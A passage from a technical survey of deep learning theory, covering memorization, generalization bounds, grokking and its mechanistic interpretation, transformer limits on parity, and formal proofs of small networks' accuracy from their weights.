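If Feldman is right about memorization, the edit should reduce accuracy much more on rare companies than on common ones, and the random damage should show no such difference. Based on his Zipf figures, companies seen once would account for about 8% of questions if users asked about companies as often as the source mentions them. If the edit left the model guessing about these companies and changed nothing else, its accuracy on them would fall to about 10%, and its overall accuracy would fall by about 7 points.

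If the model instead still identified the rare companies' industries correctly after the edit, and their leave-one-out scores stayed high, the edit would have removed recitation but not label memorization, and the result would not count against Feldman's explanation. If the model was still correct but those scores had dropped to nearly zero, it must have been able to infer the industries from other texts, perhaps from clues in the invented names. If accuracy fell equally for rare and common companies, the component that researchers identify with memorization would not be especially important for rare cases.

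These results would test whether real networks memorize labels for the reason Feldman gives, and whether the parts that interpretability researchers have learned to remove are the ones that do this memorizing. None of the results could refute the theorem itself.

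## Theories of generalization and networks that have been taken apart

The networks in Feldman and Zhang's experiments memorized odd pictures and still labeled most new images correctly. Learning theorists call success on new examples generalization, and they measure it by the generalization gap, the error on new data minus the error on the training data. Classical theory explains a small gap by the learner having chosen from a limited class of models. If the class is too inflexible to fit arbitrary patterns, a model from it that fits the training data has probably captured a real pattern.

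### What random labels ruled out

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this explanation on image classifiers. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and trained the same networks on the true labels and on labels chosen at random. These are the results for a version of Inception with about 1.6 million weights:

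| Labels | Regularization | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | no | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | no | 100% | 9.78% |

Regularization is any measure that discourages a network from fitting noise. The measures used here were weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images.

Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so no network could be expected to score more than about 10% on new images. Surprisingly, the network fitted every random label, with unchanged settings and only somewhat longer training. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

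Without regularization, the gap was 14 points for true labels and 90 for random ones. The architecture, the images and the training procedure were the same, so none of these can explain the difference by itself. Zhang and colleagues concluded that their results rule out explanations based on three standard quantities:

- VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. For these networks it is too large to give a useful guarantee.
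- Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit coin-flip labels. These networks fit such labels almost perfectly, so it is close to its maximum.
- Uniform stability measures how much the result of training can change when someone replaces one example. It doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

Regularization isn't the explanation either, since removing it cost only about three points.

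Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that even if training reaches only a small part of the class, that part must be very flexible, because it includes networks that fit random labels. They also point out that the classical theorem is still true. It guarantees a small gap if the class is simple, and this class isn't. Zhang and colleagues therefore refuted the claim that the theorem's guarantee covers this class. Their result leaves open explanations that depend on which network training finds when the labels are true.

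### A classifier that fails when the noise is reversed

Theorists then looked for such explanations, usually by considering a smaller class of networks, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values. Most relied on uniform convergence, a guarantee that training and test error are close for every model in a class at once.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that some of these bounds get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. With 16 times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 3.3, while the bounds rose by a factor of at least 6.6. The problem was less severe when each update used more examples.

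They then constructed a case in which no choice of class can help. Here is a version with 10,000 training examples. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and an input with two parts:

- One signal coordinate equals 0.02 × y.
- Ten million noise coordinates have nothing to do with the label. They are tiny, but their squares add up to about 32.

The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. It predicts +1 if the total is positive and −1 otherwise. Its weights start at zero, and for each example, training adds y × input to them, where y is the example's label. The signal weight therefore ends up at 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. The noise weights end up as the sum of all 10,000 noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

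To see whether a prediction is correct, multiply the total by y and check whether the result is positive:

| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 200 × 0.02 = 4 | about 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| From the training set | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| From the training set, with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The noise weights contain a copy of each training example's noise, which is why the training examples score so high. The classifier makes no training errors and is wrong about roughly 4 in 100,000 new examples. But if we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the classifier gets all the altered examples wrong.

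Uniform convergence fails here because the reversed training set is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude some unlucky data sets, but it has to exclude the same ones for every classifier. Suppose it excludes 25% of all data sets. Even if each of these has a different reverse, at least half of all data sets remain along with their reverses. For any such pair, the classifier trained on one gets everything wrong on the other, although its test error is almost zero. The bound has to cover this difference, so it guarantees only that a classifier's error on a data set is within about 100 percentage points of its test error.

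Choosing a smaller class doesn't help, because the argument uses only classifiers that this training procedure produces, all with tiny test errors. The argument also doesn't require wrong labels, unlike a simpler problem that Sterkenburg and colleagues describe. In that problem, if 10% of all labels are wrong and a model fits its training labels perfectly, its gap is at least 10 points however much data it has, so no correct bound on the gap can be below 10 points.

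Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge two limits to their result. First, the bound fails because the error on one data set is far higher than the test error, and a gap in that direction is harmless. Their argument wouldn't cover a bound that only limited how far test error can exceed training error, but they know of no existing technique that is purely one-sided. Second, they don't rule out that uniform convergence works when training includes weight decay or other explicit regularization.

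Nagarajan and Kolter measured the same effect, but did not prove it, in a network trained in the ordinary way. The network had to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and the data had no separate noise coordinates. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these moved points, even with about 65,000 training examples, although its test error kept falling as the training set grew.

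They conjecture that large networks in general are like the linear classifier, in that one part of the weights captures a simple pattern and determines nearly all predictions on new data, while the other part consists of meaningless traces of the training examples.

### Bounding a more forgetful classifier

In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with a single weight, so classical theory can easily bound its error. Nagarajan and Kolter object that such a bound doesn't fully explain why the original classifier generalizes.

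Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, turned this kind of substitution into a general method. They accept that uniform convergence fails for the learned classifier, and compare it with a surrogate that depends less on the training data:

gap of the original = (test error of the original − test error of the surrogate) + gap of the surrogate + (training error of the surrogate − training error of the original)

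Only the surrogate's gap requires uniform convergence. In one of their examples, the inputs are strings of bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are ones. A hypothetical classifier is right about every string except those made by flipping every bit of a training example. With 40 bits and 1,000 training examples, it is wrong about at most one string in a billion. But it is wrong about the flipped version of every training example, so uniform convergence fails.

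The surrogate replaces the first k bits of every training example with random bits, which makes it very unlikely to misclassify any particular string. The theorem guarantees that the original classifier's average test error is at most about 0.7% if k is 20, but it gives no guarantee if k is 10.

This is only a partial defense of uniform convergence. Uniform convergence explains why the surrogate generalizes, but a separate argument has to show that the original does about as well. That argument was easy here because Negrea and colleagues designed the classifier themselves. For linear regression, they could use a surrogate trained on the same data without the label noise, though they later corrected an error in that part and now require a stronger condition on the data. Nobody has an equally convenient surrogate for every deep network.

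### Why no measure can work for every network

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 generalization measures on over 10,000 networks and found surprising failures as well as some promising candidates. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures and found, for each one, at least one set of conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalization gap.

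Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that some failures of this sort are unavoidable. Suppose there are 1,000 images, any labeling of them is possible, and the training set contains 500. A bound that depends only on the training set and the learned model has to give the same answer in these two cases:

- The model happens to match the true labels on all 1,000 images, so its error is 0%.
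- The true labels of the other 500 images are coin flips. The model gets about 250 of them wrong, so its error is about 25%.

A bound that estimates 12.5% is 12.5 points off in both cases, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues proved that an estimator that does well on simple cases of the first kind must fail for about half of all pairings of a data source with a learning algorithm that fits its training data.

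A bound could also take the training procedure into account, but there is a proven trade-off. If a procedure learns some data sources well, its test error can't be predictable for every source. In one example with 11 possible labels, any estimate of the test error is off by at least 45 percentage points more than 40% of the time.

These results apply when there is too little data to determine the right model without further assumptions. They don't show that every bound is loose for every network, and they don't rule out measuring test error on held-out examples. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others may think a bound needn't be accurate for every data source. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound state which data sources or training procedures it is meant for.

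### Compression bounds and the dispute since 2025

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theorists already had the right tools. Wilson prefers bounds that depend on how far someone can compress the particular model that training found, not on how many models training could have chosen. With n training examples and 95% confidence:

test error ≤ training error + √((0.69 × bits + 3) ÷ 2n)

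Here "bits" is roughly the size of the compressed model. The coding scheme can't depend on the training data.

If a network trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images compresses to 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits), its generalization gap is at most 24 points. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels can't be compressed that far, because ten-way random labels take about 166,000 bits to store. For that network the formula gives 107 points, which guarantees nothing because the gap can't exceed 100. The bound therefore distinguishes true labels from random ones, as Zhang and colleagues said any good measure should. Wilson reports that a 2022 bound of this type limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6%.

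Researchers have also obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models, meaning guarantees better than random guessing. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives such bounds for models with nearly a billion parameters, but only with severe compression. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) notes that models compressed this way write poor text. It counts tokens instead of documents as data points, which allows milder compression and gives bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. The paper describes these as the first non-vacuous bounds for models that people actually deploy.

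These bounds don't contradict Nagarajan and Kolter, whose result concerns particular examples. In the linear example, the noise weights record random numbers, so nobody could compress them much without changing the classifier, and a compression bound would probably fail there too. Wilson doesn't cite their paper, but does cite *Larger language models provably generalize better* (2025), which Kolter co-wrote. The successful bounds do weaken the 2019 title if it is read broadly to mean that we can't learn anything useful about real networks from theory.

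Sterkenburg and colleagues question whether compression explains generalization. A compression bound is tight only if some model that fits the data is also compressible, which depends on the data having structure. They also argue that no model is simple in itself, because a different coding scheme can make a short description long. Wilson replies to this type of objection that translating between programming languages takes at most kilobytes, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. This is a good answer for language models but not for CIFAR-10, where one extra kilobyte can add many points to the bound.

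It is also unclear how much gradient descent contributes to generalization. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fitted the data, and these networks generalized competitively. *Deep lifts* (2026) describes earlier proofs that randomly chosen networks generalize in some settings, but finds none that covers deep networks with continuous weights. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that we shouldn't expect any single classical mechanism to explain every case.

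Both sides accept the mathematics of compression bounds. The open question is why training on real data produces such compressible networks. Researchers can study this in small networks that first memorize their training data and later learn a rule.

### Grokking

In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic problems. Some reached perfect training accuracy but could not solve new problems until much later in training, when test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. They called this delayed improvement grokking.

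In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one of these networks had learned. It was a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that nobody gave the network the rules of addition.

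The network uses an algorithm based on rotations:

1. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of an angle, w × a, where w is 2π/113 times a whole number k.
2. It combines the values for a and b to get the angle of their sum, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which has its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
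4. It does this for several values of k and adds the scores.

One value of k isn't enough to pick out the right answer. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost the same as the right one, but with k = 35 it scores −0.99. The network relied on five values of k, and wrong answers can't score well on all of them.

The researchers confirmed this account with ablations. Removing one of the five key frequencies (the values of k) from the network's output made its predictions worse, while removing the frequencies outside these five improved them.

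#### Progress before test accuracy rises

Test accuracy rose quite suddenly, but Nanda and colleagues found that the algorithm had developed gradually. They tracked two measures during training:

- Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies contribute to its output. It is low if the rotation algorithm works.
- Excluded loss is the loss on training examples without the key frequencies. It is low if the network can get these examples right by memorizing them.

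They divided training into three phases. During memorization, about the first 1,400 passes through the data, training loss and excluded loss both fell while test loss stayed high. During circuit formation, up to about pass 9,400, restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose, so the network was relying more on the algorithm. Test loss stayed high because the memorized answers interfered with the output for new pairs. During cleanup, up to about pass 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorized answers, and the network finally did well on new pairs.

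This is much better evidence for a change of mechanism than the accuracy curves alone. Wilson cites research showing that even linear models can grok, so a late rise in test accuracy doesn't prove that a network has switched from memorizing to an algorithm. But researchers can calculate the measures only after they know the key frequencies, which they learned by taking the finished network apart.

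Related structure appears in other settings. According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), researchers have extended the analysis to modular multiplication and sums of more than two numbers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic structure in diffusion models, networks best known for generating images.

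### A second way to add

Some networks learn modular addition differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found two main algorithms. The Clock algorithm, described above, multiplies cosines and sines to add angles.

The Pizza algorithm starts with the average of the two points on the circle:

average = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (the point at angle w(a + b)/2)

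The direction of the average depends on a + b, so the network can use it to find the answer. The average's length depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle. If they are on opposite sides, the average is at the center and has no direction, so the network needs other frequencies to find the sum for such pairs.

The researchers could tell the algorithms apart because only the Pizza's confidence in the right answer depends on the distance between a and b. Networks with ordinary attention tended to use the Clock, and those with uniform attention used the Pizza. Some networks ran several algorithms in parallel, and small changes in settings or starting weights could change which ones they learned.

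So finding that a network adds angles by multiplying cosines and sines may explain why that network generalizes without explaining why networks in general do so on this task. Both algorithms place numbers on circles, which might be part of a more general explanation, but even that would apply only to tasks with a similar cyclical structure.

### Predicting that a network will unlearn

Nanda and colleagues described how the rotation algorithm replaces memorization, but not why training favors it. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) suggest that a network contains a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, and that the generalizing one takes longer to learn but is more efficient. A more efficient circuit needs smaller weights to put the right answer ahead of the alternatives by the same margin, so weight decay gradually favors it.

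Which circuit needs less weight depends on the number of training examples. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for each extra example, whereas a generalizing circuit doesn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that memorizing needs one unit of weight per example and generalizing needs 2,000 units in total. Memorizing then needs less weight with 500 examples, but generalizing needs less with 3,000, and the network eventually groks.

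The theory led them to predict two effects that nobody had reported:

- Ungrokking happens when researchers take a network that has grokked and continue training it on a data set below the critical size, which is 2,000 in the invented example. Memorizing is now cheaper, so the network should go back to it and lose its accuracy on new problems.
- Semi-grokking happens close to the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient. Test accuracy should rise late in training but stop well short of 100%.

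They observed both. They also predicted that ungrokking would start at a fairly sharp threshold, and that changing the strength of weight decay wouldn't move this threshold, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion. The results matched both predictions. To check that memorizing becomes less efficient with more data, they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorized.

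These predictions are stronger evidence than a good fit to existing grokking curves, because other accounts gave little reason to expect a network to lose a perfect solution while training on correct examples. Ordinary forgetting could explain some loss of accuracy, but it doesn't explain the sharp threshold as easily. The theory is less convincing as a general account of deep learning because it relies on weight decay. Researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, and Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers also generalized well without it.

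### Looking for traces of the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter's conjecture is about what the weights contain, so interpretability researchers could test it. This would be easy in the linear example. Multiplying the noise weights by the noise in a data point and then by its label gives about 32 if the point was in the training set, and usually a number within 2 or 3 of zero if it wasn't. In a deep network, researchers would first have to find the part of the weights that plays the same role as the noise weights.

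Merullo and colleagues may have found a network whose weights consist of a simple part plus traces of the training set. After they removed the flattest directions from the weights of an image classifier trained partly on random labels, it reproduced almost none of those labels and classified new images more accurately. We would expect both changes if the weights had this structure. They don't connect their result with uniform convergence, so that connection is an inference.

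It supports only half of what the 2019 argument needs to show that uniform convergence fails. The argument also needs a data set that is as probable as the training set but that the network gets wrong. Nobody knows how to reverse the "noise" in a photograph of a cat and get another realistic photograph of a cat. A researcher who had isolated the traces could search for realistic images that activate them in the opposite direction. If she found traces but showed that no such images exist, the argument wouldn't apply to that network.

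Nanda and colleagues trained their modular addition network with weight decay, which Nagarajan and Kolter explicitly set aside. The cleanup phase, which leaves little of the network's memorized answers, therefore doesn't count against the conjecture. A fairer test would look for traces of memorized answers in networks that generalize without any regularization.

A fully grokked network also can't be an example of the failure, because a network that adds all 12,769 pairs correctly makes no errors from which to build a bad data set. If training produces such a network from nearly every training set of a given size, then training and test error are both zero for all of those networks, and uniform convergence holds trivially. None of these papers makes this point. It means that the most completely understood cases of generalization are unsuitable for testing the 2019 argument, which needs a network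 that still makes errors.

### One explained network and a general bound

Nanda and colleagues explain why a particular network is right about pairs that were not in its training data. A generalization bound, by contrast, is meant to indicate how well a network will do on new data before anyone works out its algorithm. Taking networks apart can't show that no such bound exists, because that is a claim about every possible bound. It requires a proof, and Gastpar and colleagues prove it only for bounds that have to be accurate for every data source.

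Their second theorem also seems to limit what interpretability can predict, although they don't discuss this. It covers any estimate based on the training procedure and the training set. Someone who has both, including the random numbers used in training, could rerun the training and get every weight. Anything she learned from the weights would still depend only on those two things, so however well she understood the circuits, she couldn't reliably predict the test error for every possible data source.

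To predict how well a network generalizes, a researcher needs to know what it computes and also have some reason to believe that new data follow the same rule. The researchers who studied modular addition could conclude that the network would do well on new pairs because they knew that the correct answers were sums modulo 113. If the correct answer to every pair outside the training set were one higher, training would produce the same network, with the same rotation algorithm, but it would be wrong about every new pair.

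## Limits on what a network can compute, and proofs from its weights

Nanda and colleagues' addition network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone can find out whether it always adds correctly by running it on all of them. Most tasks have far too many inputs for that, and a task on text of any length has infinitely many. People who say that a network can't do such a task may mean quite different things:

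- No setting of the weights would make a network of this design do it.
- Some setting would, but training rarely finds it.
- This particular trained network gets some inputs wrong.

A single working network refutes the first claim, even if somebody built it by hand. It is no evidence against the other two.

The best-studied example is parity, the question of whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A person can answer it by reading from left to right and remembering only whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. But changing any one symbol changes the answer, so a network that ignores a single symbol gets some strings wrong.

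### Why one symbol loses influence

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved two results about parity. One concerns hard attention, a simplified design in which each attention head takes information only from the highest-scoring position. Hahn showed how to fix a small fraction of the symbols, for any such transformer, so that they capture most of the attention. The output then depends on only a limited number of the other symbols, however long the string is. Flipping one of the ignored symbols changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer must be wrong about some long strings.

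Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. The network computes these weights from scores, and the weights add up to 1. If every score lies between −A and A, the weight of one position among n is at most

1 ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × e^(−2A))

When A is 1, this maximum is 6.9% for 101 positions and 0.7% for 1,001. Hahn proved that the dilution persists through all the layers, so if the network's weights stay fixed, changing one symbol changes the final activation by at most a constant divided by n.

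A network of this kind must therefore give nearly the same probability of "odd" to two long strings that differ in one symbol, although one is odd and the other even. Hahn concluded that its predictions become no better than chance, as measured by cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving the right answer a low probability. This result doesn't limit accuracy, because a correct answer counts even if the network gives it a probability of only 50.001%. Hahn explained that proving equally strong limits on the accuracy of soft attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

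The result is about very long strings and may not restrict a real model on strings of ordinary length. If A is 5, a single position among 1,001 could still get 96% of the attention. Hahn also points out that for any maximum length, someone can construct a transformer that is perfect up to that length. To apply the theorem to a trained model, a researcher would have to work out from the model's weights how large its scores can get.

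### A transformer built by hand

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a two-layer transformer that gives the right answer for strings of every length. Let k be the number of ones in the string and n the number of positions, including a marker at position 0.

1. The first layer averages over all positions to get k/n.
2. Each position compares its own number with k. Only position k produces a signal.
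3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd-numbered positions and another to even-numbered ones. The network subtracts the second head's result from the first's, which gives a positive number if k is odd and a negative number if k is even.

For example, the string 0110100 has three ones, so only position 3 produces a signal, and the result is positive because 3 is odd.

Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it made no mistakes. But its confidence drops quickly as the strings get longer. With one possible setting of its weights, it assigns "odd" a probability of 50.38% for an odd string when n is 10, 50.0038% when n is 100 and 50.000038% when n is 1,000.

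This construction refutes the claim that no soft-attention transformer can classify strings of every length correctly. Hahn writes in the abstract that self-attention can't model languages like parity under either hard or soft attention, which can be read as making that claim. The construction uses soft attention, so it doesn't affect the hard-attention theorem, and its fading confidence is what the soft-attention theorem predicts.

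Chiang and Cholak also prevented the fading with layer normalization, a standard step that rescales a list of activations to a fixed spread and so can magnify a tiny signal. Hahn's proof assumes that a small change in the activations can't cause a disproportionately large change later, and this rescaling violates that assumption. In practice, programmers add a small constant to the divisor to keep the arithmetic stable. This restores the assumption, and the network's confidence still falls as strings get longer.

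#### More realistic constructions

The hand-built network is arguably unrealistic, because each position's encoding depends on the length of the whole string. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removed this dependence by using three layers. However, every position had to attend to all the others, whereas in language models a position can usually attend only to earlier ones.

In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) give a four-layer construction that avoids both problems and needs no layer normalization. This construction makes it hard to defend the claim that realistic transformers can't represent parity.

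They also proved that one layer is never enough to compute parity. In a one-layer transformer, each number that an attention head outputs is a ratio of two sums, with a separate term for each symbol, and the final decision depends on a fixed set of polynomial conditions on those sums. This limits the function's average sensitivity, which is the number of symbols whose change would alter the answer, averaged over all strings. For strings of n symbols, the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows no faster than roughly √n, but parity's is n. A one-layer transformer can decide whether most symbols are 1s, for example, a task whose average sensitivity is only about 8 for strings of 101 symbols. Chiang and Cholak's network computes parity with two layers, so two is the minimum.

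### Solutions that training avoids

Chiang and Cholak also tried to train transformers on parity, first with the same number of layers and heads as in their construction and then with many other settings, but every attempt failed. To see why their own solution is hard to find, they varied the one weight that computes k/n. The loss rose and fell so rapidly around the correct value that gradient descent could hardly return to it after a small displacement.

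In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved that this fragility extends beyond one construction. Attention dilutes each symbol, so a transformer that computes parity on long strings has to amplify small differences, either with large weights or with layer normalization that divides by a very small number. This also amplifies small errors in the weights. They showed that if a network is wide enough relative to its depth, even a tiny random change to its weights substantially alters its predictions on sufficiently long strings.

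They tested this by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 symbols. For parity, the solutions became steadily more fragile as the strings got longer. For less sensitive tasks, such as reporting the first symbol, the solutions were orders of magnitude less fragile, and their fragility hardly increased with length.

Training sometimes succeeded on short strings. In 39 successful runs with 25 symbols, fragility rose sharply just as the loss fell to zero, and the amplification from layer normalization also rose during learning. These measurements support the explanation that parity is hard to learn because it requires amplification. The proof alone is weaker support because it describes how the loss changes around a solution, not the path training takes. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge this, and add that their theorem concerns the limit of very long strings and may not apply to transformers whose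 positions cannot attend to later ones.

Dilution also explains a failure on a much easier task. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to recognize strings that begin with 1. Networks trained on strings of 10 symbols did barely better than guessing on strings of 1,000. The researchers found that the first position of the longer strings received less attention in networks trained on shorter strings. When they multiplied the attention scores by log n and retrained, the networks classified the long strings perfectly. A theorem about confidence helped them find the cause of real mistakes, though it didn't imply that those mistakes had to happen.

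### Writing down intermediate steps

The parity theorems above cover networks that must answer in one pass. A language model can instead write an intermediate result and read it back before continuing. For the string 1101, it could write the running parity after each symbol, giving 1, 0, 0, 1, where the last digit is the answer.

Each new digit depends only on the next symbol and the previous digit, so the sensitivity of a step is at most 2 however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of each step also stays bounded for any task that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do by reading symbols in order. When they trained a transformer to write out running parities, its solutions showed little fragility even at a length of around 300.

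The network still has a fixed number of layers, but it now runs them more times on longer strings, so its success does not contradict the one-pass theorems. The extra passes may greatly expand what a network can represent. Chiang and Cholak cite proofs that, under certain idealizations, a transformer that can write for an unlimited number of steps can carry out any computation a computer can.

Anyone who cites parity as a limit on chatbots has to say whether the chatbot is allowed to write before it answers. If it is, the theorem about a single pass applies to each pass but not to the whole calculation.

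### From short strings to all strings

A trained network that is right about every string of up to 20 symbols may still be wrong about longer ones. Two papers from 2026 examine when tests on short strings are enough.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that, for transformers in general, no program can calculate how long the examples must be to guarantee correct answers on all longer strings. The proof holds even for a two-layer version of a formal language closely related to transformers. If the network stores its numbers with fixed precision, as real computers do, a program can calculate a sufficient length, but that length can be exponentially large. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) shows that if two fixed-precision transformers agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree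 on all strings.

In principle, someone could establish what a fixed-precision network does on infinitely many strings by testing it on finitely many. But there are about 10³⁰ binary strings of length 100 alone, so this is rarely practical, and the alternative is to reason from the weights.

### Proving how accurate one network is

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of small transformers to prove how accurate the transformers are. They trained 151 networks to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks give the correct answer for about 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

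The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the input is 10, 50, 20, 45, the 50 gets roughly 480 times as much attention as the 45, so the network outputs 50.

The most obvious way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input, which gives an exact figure but takes a lot of computing. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it requires, and found two main ways to shorten proofs.

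First, they proved that a network of this design gives the right answer for an input if it does so for certain simpler inputs. These have the same largest number and the same last number, and at most one other number fills the remaining places. For example, checking inputs such as 10, 50, 10, 45 and 20, 50, 20, 45 is enough to show that the network gives the right answer for 10, 50, 20, 45. The same simple cases also help show that it is correct on many other inputs.

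Second, they used the finding that attention depends on the size of the number attended to and hardly at all on the last number in the list. This let them group all sufficiently small numbers and check only the group's worst case.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simpler inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
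| Also group small numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee gets weaker because the shorter proofs assume the worst about everything they don't calculate. Without one technique for combining these worst cases more carefully, the guarantee in the last row drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

A proof of this sort covers every possible input to the network, which a test on sampled inputs can't do. It applies only to that network's weights, so someone has to repeat the calculation for any other network, even one from the same training procedure. A low guaranteed accuracy isn't evidence that a network is inaccurate.

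#### A check on explanations

These proofs also test whether an explanation is right. Some replace the table of attention scores with a single simple pattern. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantees tended to be better for networks that fitted the pattern more closely.

The guarantee remains true even if the explanation behind it is mistaken, though the mistake can make it useless. This is an advantage over some of the tests described earlier, such as the flexible alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues could fit perfectly to random networks.

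Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used this advantage to assess rival explanations. Their networks had to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had proposed two accounts of how such networks do this, but neither was enough to prove a useful guarantee of accuracy. Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed. Their explanation gave a proof that ran three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. That is strong evidence for the explanation in those networks. In the others, the explanation may be incomplete, or the networks may work differently.

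#### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to longer chains of reasoning is that small errors accumulate. The attention scores in Gross and colleagues' networks come from multiplying several matrices, and a simple pattern approximates the product well. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial.

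Suppose each layer of a deep network adds an error of 0.001 and can at most double any error it receives. After 20 layers, a worst-case proof has to allow for an error of about 1,049, even if the real errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel. If so, a better understanding of the features won't be enough to produce short proofs.

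### Attempts on larger networks

Wu and colleagues' *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the method to networks with MLPs. It explains the MLP in a modular-addition network as approximating an integral, and reports using this to bound the network's error much faster than by trying every input.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) attempts a proof about a real language model, a 33-million-parameter network that writes children's stories. The aim was to avoid devising a new proof by hand for every model. The paper uses a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with one shared dictionary of features, and shows how to turn that dictionary into a proof about the model. The resulting bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

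Much of the error came from features that affect the same neuron at once, because the proof considers only the strongest feature at each neuron. The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on these interactions. When they kept only the strongest feature, the crosscoder retained 63% of its performance in the layer they examined, compared with 10% without the penalty. This reduces one source of error but still doesn't yield a useful guarantee for the full model.

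Some work has reached larger models by accepting weaker guarantees. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) presents certificates for models as large as Llama-3.2-3B, with about 3 billion parameters. Each certificate records how closely a replacement for part of the model matches the original on a chosen set of prompts. The replacements in the experiments were copies of the original weights, so the experiments didn't test an explanation of what those weights do.

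Andric also proved a computer-checked theorem that limits how far the errors of the parts can add up. The theorem assumes a limit on each part's error for every input, but the certificates measure errors only on the chosen prompts. The theorem is correct, but Andric acknowledges that it has not been proved to apply to the model beyond those prompts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents methods that find circuits in several vision models that provably agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs, not just on individual examples.

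The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, now aims for accurate estimates instead of worst-case proofs. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Researchers estimated the error rate of a 10-parameter network at 1 in 13,000 using a few calculations on its weights. An equally good estimate from running the network would have required tens of thousands of random inputs.

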